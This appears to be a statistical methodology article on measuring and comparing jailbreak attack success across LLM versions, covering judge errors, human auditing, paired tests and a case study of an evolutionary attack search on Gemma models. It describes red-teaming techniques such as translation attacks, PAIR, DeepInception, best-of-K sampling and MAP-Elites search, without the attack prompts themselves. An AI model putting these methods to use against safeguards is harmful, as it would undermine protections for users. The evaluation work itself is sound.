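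A judge's errors can distort comparisons between models even when the same judge scores every model. If its error rates are the same for every model, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's true positive rate and its false positive rate, so the gap shrinks. If the error rates differ between models, the ranking can change too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five judges from different companies vote on each apparent success and required at least four to agree. It argues that gaps between models are unaffected because the panel never changes, but both effects can occur with a fixed panel.

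False positives matter most for models that rarely fail. Suppose attacks truly succeed on 2% of requests to both the old and new versions, and the judge catches 80% of successes on each. If the judge's false positive rate is 3% on the old version and 1% on the new one, the measured success rates are 4.5% and 2.6%. Successful attacks appear to have fallen by over 40% because the judge's false positive rate fell, even though the true success rate stayed the same.

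A false positive rate this low is hard to measure. Timm and colleagues labelled 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and found no false positives, but the 95% interval for the rate extended to 3.7%. A measured success rate of 3% on that model could therefore be due entirely to judge errors.

### How much the choice of judge matters

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Yujie Mu, September 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The first, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from four older models under five attacks, each labelled by three people. Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It excludes explicit refusals, so its cases are harder to judge.

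Five of the judges are procedures that any capable language model can carry out, and Mu ran them all on the same Qwen model. HarmBench's judge is a separate trained classifier. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier came third, with 88.3% on JailbreakQR. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

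Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. People labelled only 73 of the 330 JailMeter-Eva responses as successes, so a judge that called every response a failure would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes were actually successes. Mu's figures imply that it wrongly counted 30 failures as successes and missed 18 successes. These errors partly cancel out, giving a measured success rate of 26% against a true rate of 22%, but they might not cancel out on another model.

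The same team created JADES and JailbreakQR, so JailbreakQR's labels may favour JADES's definition of success. But JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which was created by the team behind the rival judge JailMeter, so favourable labels can't explain the whole result. A more important limitation for comparing versions is that Mu reports combined results for JailbreakQR's four models, which can't show whether a judge is stricter with some models than others.

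*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) looked at how the choice of judge affects conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests and compared three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a larger Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. This attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 responses that the classifier's selection step had chosen for the Vicuna model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

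The table shows the average success rate over all eight attacks for each model.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

All three judges put the models in the same order, but the gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B is 29, 3 or 13 points, depending on the judge. For individual attacks, even the order can change. Under PAIR, the classifier gave an attack success rate of 60% for Llama 2 and 34% for Qwen3-8B, while the Qwen3 judge gave 8% and 20%. A tester who had used only PAIR could have found either model safer, depending on the judge.

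Changing how many attempts each attack was allowed also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with five separate searches, while DeepInception, which hides the request in a story, succeeded 32% of the time with one try. With one search, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time, while DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time with five tries. The Qwen3 judge scored both versions of the test.

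Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so their results show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong. An informal check of their repeated-sampling experiment on Llama 2 suggests that the Qwen3 judge came closest to the true success rate. They found a harmful answer to about 42% of the requests, while the Qwen3 judge had counted 50% of the requests as successes, the classifier 80% and the phrase search 100%.

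A judge that seems very accurate on single responses can badly inflate the measured success rate when an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts is $1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%$.

Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives. They collected 6,642 human labels for responses that a version of StrongREJECT had counted as successes, and people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing.

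Schwinn and colleagues tested HarmBench's classifier only on responses that another judge had already flagged. That left out most of the clear refusals, which are easy to judge, and may explain why their results seem to contradict Mu, who found that the classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of JailbreakQR. Their results probably exaggerate how often judges are wrong across a whole test, but they are realistic for the responses that decide a best-of-$K$ rate.

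### Auditing a judge

A tester can check a judge with a modest number of human labels:

1. Write down the criterion, with rules for awkward cases such as a refusal followed by real help. Ask the annotators to label the same ten responses, discuss their differences and clarify the rules.
2. For each model, draw one random sample from the responses that the judge counted as successes and another from those it counted as failures. Cover every attack.
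3. Show annotators the original request and the response, but hide the model's name, the attack and the judge's verdict.
4. Have two annotators label each response independently, measure how well they agree, and ask a third person to settle their differences.
5. Calculate the TPR and FPR for each model, with intervals.
6. Run a second judge, from a different developer and with a different design, on all the responses.

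The two samples in step 2 need weighting. Suppose the judge counts 100 of 1,000 responses as successes, and annotators label 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. They agree with 40 of the 50 successes and find two that the judge missed. Scaled to the full set, that is 80 successes caught and 36 missed, so the true success rate is 11.6%, the TPR is 69% and the FPR is 2.3%. Calculating the error rates directly from the 100 labels would wrongly give a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 17%. If a model has only a few apparent successes, annotators should label all of them.

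Hiding the judge's verdict from annotators matters because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict and so biased annotators towards it.

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

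Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can also be used to compare a judge with people. The judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* was 88.0% accurate, but its kappa was only 0.517.

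The FAR.AI audit is a good example of most of these steps. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 responses from four models, and a second annotator labelled a fifth of them, with an inter-annotator kappa of 0.80. The automated judge disagreed with the human label on 84 responses, of which 74 were initially counted as missed successes and ten as false positives. Reviewers relabelled these responses without seeing the earlier verdicts, and reversed 16 of the 74 human labels and two of the ten. After this review, the judge's false positive rate was 2.3%, and it missed 23.6% of true successes. It missed similar shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), which supports comparing those two models.

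The second review mattered most for GPT-5.5. The annotator had labelled five attacks on that model as successful and the judge had labelled all five as failures, but reviewers sided with the judge each time, which left no successes from which to estimate a TPR. Rechecking only disagreements also favours the judge, because every reversed label turns an apparent error into a correct verdict. A fairer review would include some responses on which the judge and the annotator had agreed.

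### Signs that a judge has failed

An impossible corrected rate is the clearest sign. On the human-labelled sample for the MLCommons benchmark, the judge missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. In the benchmark itself, it flagged 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. The correction gives

$$\frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{0.836 - 0.379} = -0.42$$

or a true success rate of −42%. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses would have flagged at least that share of all responses, so its error rate in the benchmark must have been much lower than in the labelled sample. The sample came from only 15 requests and a different set of models, while the benchmark used 264 requests. The published error rates therefore can't correct its results. They also can't settle why three large models appeared safer under attack than without one, which Maple and colleagues say could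 reflect real resistance, a failure to understand the disguised requests, or errors by the judge.

Having too few labels can also produce corrected rates below zero. In the study of product recommendations, one estimate of the judge's false positive rate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

Another warning sign is a TPR − FPR that is close to zero or clearly differs between versions. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model, with an interval, and making a weaker claim when it looks bad. If agreement between annotators is low, the tester needs a clearer criterion for success before looking for a better judge.

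A second judge is most informative when it disagrees with the first. If the new version looks safer under one judge and less safe under the other, the tester cannot justify claiming an improvement until people have labelled the responses the judges disagree on. Agreement is weaker evidence because judges can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

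If no judge passes the audit, the tester can compare the versions using human labels alone. With a few hundred randomly chosen responses from each version, the tester will miss small differences, but the result won't depend on how accurately a judge labels responses in each model's style.

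## Sampling responses and testing whether a difference is real

Even with a good judge, two equally safe versions can score differently by chance. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so a second run of the same test would produce different responses. The score also depends on which requests the tester chose, and an equally good set would have given a slightly different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first source of variation "prediction noise" and the second "data noise".

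### Why one response per request is a poor basis

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often changing the random seed or temperature changes whether a model refuses a request. Four open-weight models were given 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 responses to the same request received different labels for 18–28% of requests.

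The table shows the share of requests whose label changed between the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These figures overstate how often a success-or-failure verdict would change, because they include changes between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that flipped across all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were far less stable than any other kind, probably because it's unclear which of them a model should refuse.

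Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The hardware can round its sums slightly differently from run to run, and a single changed token can change the rest of the response. Qwen2.5 produced identical text in all five runs for only 154 requests (17.6%). The judge also gave mixed labels to the identical responses for nine of these requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) likewise found that repeating a test at temperature 0 changed 1.0–4.3% of refusal verdicts.

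Random flips partly cancel out in an average, so they distort a success rate less than they distort claims about particular requests. Suppose that 30 requests each have a 50% chance of breaking a model. In each of two runs, about 15 requests will break it, but the results will differ between runs for about 15 requests. A tester who mistook the second run for a new version would report seven or eight newly successful requests, although the model had not changed.

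A tester can measure this noise by comparing two samples from the same version. Kaplan (2026) did this for 40 combinations of model and settings in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. On a set of 180 questions about whether a model would seek more resources than it needs, two samples from the same model typically differed by about three points. Most of the noise came from the model and only 2–16% from the judge, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a steadier judge.

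Asking each request several times reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows this by splitting the variance of a measured rate into two parts. With $n$ requests, $K$ responses to each, and a success probability of $p_i$ on request $i$,

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{K}\right)$$

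Only the second part shrinks as $K$ grows. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling four responses per request instead of one halves the variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. If a tester can collect 1,500 responses, 1,500 different requests therefore give a more precise average than 300 requests asked five times each. Repeats are useful when good requests are scarce, or when the tester needs to know which requests get past the safety training.

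The right number of repeats for that second purpose depends on the temperature. Larsen compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label of all five seeds. They agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three responses at temperature 1.0 raised agreement to 94.8%. These figures are slightly too high because the responses being checked also counted towards the majority.

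Miller advises against testing at temperature 0 to remove the noise, unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest, because changing the temperature also changes the model's behaviour. A tester should use the temperature that users will get.

### One comparison worked in full

Suppose a tester sends the same 300 requests to an old and a new version, once each. Attacks succeed on 60 requests with the old version (20%) and 45 with the new one (15%), so the rate falls by five points. If the two results came from separate sets of requests, the standard error of the change would be

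$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{300} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{300}} = 0.031$$

or 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −11.1 to +1.1 points. It includes zero, so the tester couldn't rule out that the versions are equally vulnerable.

But both versions answered the same requests, and the tester kept the individual results:

| | New version breaks | New version holds | Total |
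|---|---|---|---|
| Old version breaks | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Old version holds | 10 | 230 | 240 |
| Total | 45 | 255 | 300 |

If the two versions' failures were unrelated, we would expect only about nine requests to break both. Here 35 do, because some requests are harder to refuse than others. A paired analysis removes this shared difficulty by looking at the change on each request. With $b = 25$ requests that break only the old version, $c = 10$ that break only the new one, and $n = 300$, the standard error is

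$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = 0.0195$$

The change is still −5 points, but the 95% interval now runs from −8.8 to −1.2, so the same responses that were inconclusive before now support an improvement.

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce the 25–10 split. It excludes the 265 requests on which the versions agree, because they don't show which version is safer. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of the other 35 requests would be as likely to break one version as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25–10, in either direction, happens in 1.7% of sets of 35 tosses, so the p-value is 0.017.

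Many papers use an approximation to this calculation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(15-1)^2}{35} = 5.6$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 5.6 corresponds to a p-value of 0.018. The approximation is poor when the versions disagree on only a few requests. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python model-comparison library that switches to the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

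McNemar's test needs one verdict per request and version. If the tester has taken five responses to each request, the equivalent method is to average each version's five verdicts and subtract the old version's average from the new version's. The tester then calculates the standard error from the 300 differences, one per request. Treating the 1,500 responses per version as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

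The new version can show a significant improvement on average and still be worse on some of the ten requests that broke only that version. Some of those ten failures may be random, so the tester should send each request to both versions many more times before deciding whether the update made the model easier to break with any of them.

Published comparisons often give only the totals. With totals of 60 and 45, the versions could disagree on as few as 15 requests or as many as 105. The paired interval could be as narrow as −7.5 to −2.5 or as wide as −11.7 to +1.7, so readers can't tell whether the improvement is significant. Publishing $b$ and $c$ would let readers compute the interval.

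### When no attack succeeds

Suppose that none of 300 attacks on a new version succeeds. The measured rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper bound is the largest rate that would still produce 300 failures in a row at least 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} = 0.0099$$

So the true rate could be as high as about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer.

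An attacker who can try many times may well succeed even if each attempt has only a 1% chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no successes on the 520 requests in AdvBench would give an upper bound of 0.57% on the true success rate. A tester would need about 3,000 trials to have less than a 5% chance of missing a true rate of 0.1%.

The bound also covers only the kind of request and attack that the tester used. It requires independent trials, and the steps of an adaptive attack depend on one another. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has completed only one trial.

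Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model can refuse a harmful request once and still produce a harmful response when sampled many times. They sent each of 313 plain harmful requests to five chat models, once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

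| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied with one response per request but were ten percentage points apart with 10,000. Judge errors could explain some of the increase, since a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would, over 10,000 responses per request, count 63% of the requests a model always refused as broken. The judge's error rate can't have been that high on Olmo's responses, or Olmo's figure would have been far above 17.9%, but it may have been higher for other models.

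Sampling 10,000 responses per request takes too much computation for most tests. Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer responses when the model's weights are available. They altered the model's internal activity to make a copy that produces harmful responses more often, and sampled from that copy. They then weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 50 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, it counts as one-fiftieth of one. The average weight, with harmless responses counting as zero, estimates how often the original would produce harmful output. These estimates matched those from sampling the original directly but needed 10–20 times fewer responses.

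Small counts are also weak evidence of a change. If three requests broke the old version and none breaks the new one, the exact p-value is 0.25, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. Five changes in the same direction give 0.06, so the smallest result that reaches the 5% level is six changes in the same direction and none in the other.

### Prompts that share a template or topic

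Testers often make 300 prompts by putting ten requests into each of 30 jailbreak templates. If an update blocks a template, all ten of its prompts may fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts would. The usual correction is the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 when the results are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 prompts give about as much information as 158 independent ones.

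Standard errors grow by the square root of the design effect. In the worked comparison, a design effect of 1.9 widens the paired interval from (−8.8, −1.2) to about (−10.3, +0.3), so the improvement is no longer significant. Corrections of this size are common. When Miller applied a similar correction to a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

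A tester doesn't need to know $\rho$ in advance. Kaplan's questions each came in six paraphrases, so the analysis drew whole questions at random with replacement, kept all six paraphrases of each, and recalculated the difference, repeating this process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those differences gives the interval. The same method works for templates or topics, but it is unreliable with only a handful of groups. A tester who uses only three templates learns very little about jailbreaks in general.

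A result of zero successes is also weaker evidence when prompts share templates. If all ten prompts in a template always succeed or fail together, zero successes in 300 prompts are equivalent to zero in 30, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

### Many variants and many categories

A tester who compares seven variants with the original in eight categories of harm makes 56 comparisons. If all the models were equally safe, about three comparisons would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 94%.

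The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With four comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.0125, so the worked comparison's p-value of 0.017 would no longer count as significant. With 56 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.0009, and the test will miss many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The tester ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $0.05/m$, and reports that difference and all those with smaller p-values. If five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the tester reports the first three differences, compared with only the first under Bonferroni.

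*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), a study of idiom comprehension, applied this correction to McNemar tests between many pairs of models. Most pairs still differed significantly. The exceptions were pairs with nearly equal scores or pairs from the same family or size class, which suggests that models from the same family will often be the hardest to tell apart.

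Both corrections reduce false alarms but also make real differences harder to detect. In a safety test, missing a real weakness is usually the worse mistake. A sensible compromise is to name one main comparison in advance, test it at the full 5% level, and treat surprising results in particular categories as leads to check with new requests.

### "No significant change" and a set margin

Developers often want to show that an update or a compressed copy is no worse than the original. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, because a small test can miss a large change.

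Kaplan found that Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 78.6% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. The 8.5-point fall wasn't significant, because the test had only 35 harmful requests. Kaplan calculated that a set of that size is only large enough to reliably detect changes of at least 11–23 points, depending on the models compared. Reporting "no significant change" would be accurate, but a customer could easily take it to mean that the fine-tuning was harmless.

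To support a claim of "no worse", the tester sets a margin before the test, such as two points, and calculates a 90% interval for the change in the attack success rate. If the whole interval lies below +2, the tester can conclude that any worsening is smaller than two points. (The interval is 90% because only its upper end matters here, which leaves a 5% risk of error.) These invented results show how this differs from an ordinary significance test:

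| Update | Change in attack success rate | 90% interval | Significantly worse? | Worsening below 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | −4.0 to +4.0 | No | Not shown |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 | No | Yes |
| C | +1.2 | +0.5 to +1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| D | +3.5 | +2.3 to +4.7 | Yes | No |

Update A has the best estimate but the weakest evidence. Update C is measurably worse than the original, but by an amount the tester had decided in advance to accept.

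A tester has to set the margin before seeing the interval, because afterwards they can always pick a margin that the interval satisfies. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of software testing, is a good example. One of its experiments had a margin of two points set in advance, so it could test for equivalence. An earlier experiment had no margin, so the paper reports only that the experiment detected no effect.

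### Repeating the attack search

Adaptive attacks add another source of chance because the search for jailbreaks is partly random. A second search with a different seed can find stronger or weaker attacks. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, three searches against the same Gemma 2 model ended with success rates from 9.7% to 30.6%, so a single search could have made the model look either fairly safe or quite vulnerable.

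To compare two versions, the tester should therefore repeat the whole search several times on each and treat each search as one observation, however many prompts it produced. A permutation test can then check whether the two sets of success rates differ. With three searches per version, there are six rates and $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to divide them into two groups of three. If the versions are equally vulnerable, every division is equally likely. The result is strongest when all three rates for one version are higher than all three for the other. Two of the 20 divisions are that extreme, one in each direction, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10.

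In general, with $n$ searches per version, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

| Searches per version | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

With three searches per version, even the largest difference cannot be significant at the 5% level. The Gemma study's first version reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032 from three seeds. Its second version withdrew them, describing them as the result of a programming error, and made no claims of significance. Four searches per version are enough for a single comparison. Comparing every pair among four versions involves six comparisons, so a study that does this with a Bonferroni correction needs five searches per version.

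Repeating the search doesn't show how much the results would vary by chance if the developer trained the model again.

### How many requests a test needs

Miller gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of $\delta$ at the two-sided 5% level, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

requests, where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two versions' results. Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of requests.

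The table uses this formula with one response per request and rounds up to the next ten. The column for separate requests assumes attacks succeed 20% of the time on the old version and less often on the new one. The other columns assume both versions get the same requests and their results differ on 12% of them, which is about the same share as in the worked comparison. The grouped column also assumes ten prompts per template and a design effect of 1.9. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a worsening of that size if the true change is zero, with a one-sided 5% risk of error.

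| Size of change | Separate requests, per version | Same requests, independent | Same requests, grouped by template | Ruling out a worsening, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,040 | 2,350 | 4,460 | 1,860 |
| 5 points | 910 | 370 | 710 | 300 |
| 10 points | 200 | 90 | 170 | 80 |

By this standard, the worked comparison was slightly too small, because 300 requests gave it only about a 73% chance of detecting a true change of five points. A tester who doesn't know how often the versions will disagree can run a small pilot or use Wang's rule of thumb that $V$ is roughly $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is one version's rate. For a rate of 20%, the rule gives a $V$ of 0.16, which increases the paired figures by about a third or more. Wang derived the rule from tests of ability, so a pilot is safer for jailbreaks.

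Models that rarely fail need much larger tests, because even a big relative improvement is a small change in percentage points. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,670 separate requests per version. A test using AdvBench's 520 requests would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

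## Comparing successive releases of one family

Newer releases do not always resist jailbreaks better than older ones. Published attacks succeed less often on newer Llama and GPT models, but Google's Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2, and an attack written for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. Developers can study the attacks that worked on one release before they train the next, which should help, but they also change many other things between releases, and some of those changes can weaken refusals.

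### How the Gemma study searched for attacks

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Subhadip Mitra of Rota Labs tested one model from each of four Gemma versions, which Google released between 2024 and 2026. Mitra ran new attacks on each model and also replayed them on the other three, so the study is a good example of both methods.

The attacks came from MAP-Elites, a search method that imitates evolution and keeps a varied collection of solutions instead of a single best one. The program fills a grid in which each cell represents one combination of attack strategy, text encoding and category of harm. With six strategies and six encodings, each category has 36 cells. In every round, the program alters and recombines stored attacks, sends the results to the model, and has a judge score the responses. A new attack replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. Each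 search ran for 200 rounds of 50 attacks, or about 10,000 attempts, and Mitra ran three searches per model with different seeds.

The requests came from HarmBench's set of 400, which covers seven categories. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged every response during both the searches and the replays. Responses scored 0 for a refusal, 0.3 for a relevant but harmless answer, and 1 for a harmful answer to the request. Mitra counted an attack as successful if the judge labeled the response harmful and not a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in the final grid that met this test.

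Because the denominator is unusual, a rate of 33.7% does not mean that a third of harmful requests get through. The search can fill several cells with the same easy request, which raises the rate, but it must also fill cells for combinations that rarely work, which lowers it. The four models' rates are still comparable because the search was the same each time. However, the surviving attacks use different requests on different models, so a tester can't pair them across models for analysis.

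### Results for the four versions

The table gives the November 2026 results. The figures after "±" are standard deviations across the three searches. "Plain requests" are the 400 HarmBench requests, sent once to each model with no search.

| Model | Size | Accepts images | Success, plain requests | Success, after search | Not refused, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7B | No | 5.2% | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 59.4% |
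| Gemma 2 | 9B | No | 5.2% | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | Yes | 11.3% | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | Yes | 4.6% | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 did worst and Gemma 4 best. All three searches on Gemma 3 ended between 32.9% and 35.2%, above every search on Gemma 2 (9.7–30.6%) and Gemma 4 (7.5–14.8%). Three searches per model are too few for a statistically significant result, so Mitra describes the pattern as directional. Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 were too close to rank.

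The plain requests provide stronger statistical evidence than the searches. Gemma 3's rate on them was 6.1 points higher than Gemma 2's, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 9.9 points even if we treat the two sets of 400 responses as separate samples. It was 6.7 points higher than Gemma 4's, with an interval of 3.0 to 10.4. Both differences remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs. Gemma 3's poor result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests, although errors by the judge could still explain it.

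The 400 plain requests are a fixed benchmark, and Gemma 3 ranked last on them and Gemma 4 first. This undercuts Mitra's argument that a fixed benchmark would miss the rise and fall entirely. The search did show how much an attacker can gain by adapting. It raised the success rate by 22 points on Gemma 3 and only eight on Gemma 4.

Almost all of the rise in attack success from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 came from misinformation requests, where the rate went from 16.7% to 79.6%, and cybercrime requests, where it went from 47.2% to 83.3%. In Gemma 4, the cybercrime rate fell to 1.9%, but attacks still succeeded on 52.8% of misinformation cells. For a company concerned mainly with misinformation, Gemma 4 is therefore much less safe than Gemma 2, even though its overall attack success rate is lower.

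Some category results are too unstable to interpret. The three searches on Gemma 4 gave copyright success rates of 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. In the search that gave 69.4%, at least two-thirds of all successes must have been in the copyright category.

The study's weak point is its judge. Mitra had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, recheck 52 responses that the 8B judge had scored highly. The two judges agreed on 96.2% of refusal verdicts. Of the 46 responses that the 8B judge had labeled harmful, the 70B judge agreed on 34, or 74%. It confirmed 18 of 21 for cybercrime, 6 of 9 for misinformation and 5 of 10 for copyright. Cohen's kappa for the harmfulness verdicts was only 0.15, but kappa tends to be low when nearly everything in a sample has the same label, as here, so the 74% is more informative. Both judges are also Llama models, and both could be wrong.

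Judge errors could explain the whole pattern only if they differed between versions. If a third of each model's misinformation successes were false positives, the true rates would be about 53% for Gemma 3 and 11% for Gemma 2, still a large rise. If Gemma 3's style of answer causes more false positives, the real rise could be much smaller. A sample of 52 responses from four models is too small to settle this, but labelling a few hundred by hand, with equal numbers from each version, would probably be enough.

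### What changed between the two versions of the paper

The first version of Mitra's paper, published in May 2026 as *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, so its attack success rates were the figures in the last column of the table above. It also reported that Gemma 3 was significantly worse than Gemma 2 (p = 0.030).

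That p-value was too low because of a programming error. The comparison in Mitra's permutation test was too strict, so tiny rounding differences made the test skip regroupings it should have counted.

The table shows what happened to the main conclusions.

| First version, May 2026 | Second version, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 is the most vulnerable version and Gemma 4 the least | Same order, at a third to a half of the earlier rates |
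| Gemma 3 is significantly worse than Gemma 2 | Withdrawn |
| Attacks found on other versions succeed on Gemma 3 44–46% of the time | 4.5–6.7% of the time |
| Gemma 4's improvement extends beyond the attacks found on earlier versions | Weaker evidence than the first version suggested |
| Cybercrime attacks succeed almost every time on all four versions | 70%, 47%, 83% and 2% |
| Misinformation success rises from 29% on Gemma 2 to 99% on Gemma 3, then falls to 77% on Gemma 4 | Rises from 17% to 80%, then falls to 53% |

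Both criteria ranked the four models in the same order, but this was partly luck. The cybercrime results show how easily the rankings could have differed. Nearly every cybercrime attack left in Gemma 4's grid avoided a refusal, but hardly any produced output that the judge rated harmful. A reader of the first version would have concluded that Google had made no progress on cybercrime in four releases, whereas under the second version's criterion, cybercrime was one of Gemma 4's biggest improvements.

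Mitra calculates that counting non-refusals as successes overstated harmful success by two to three times for attacks on the model where the search found them, and by six to 16 times for replayed attacks. A model may not refuse a garbled or heavily disguised prompt, but it often doesn't give a harmful answer either.

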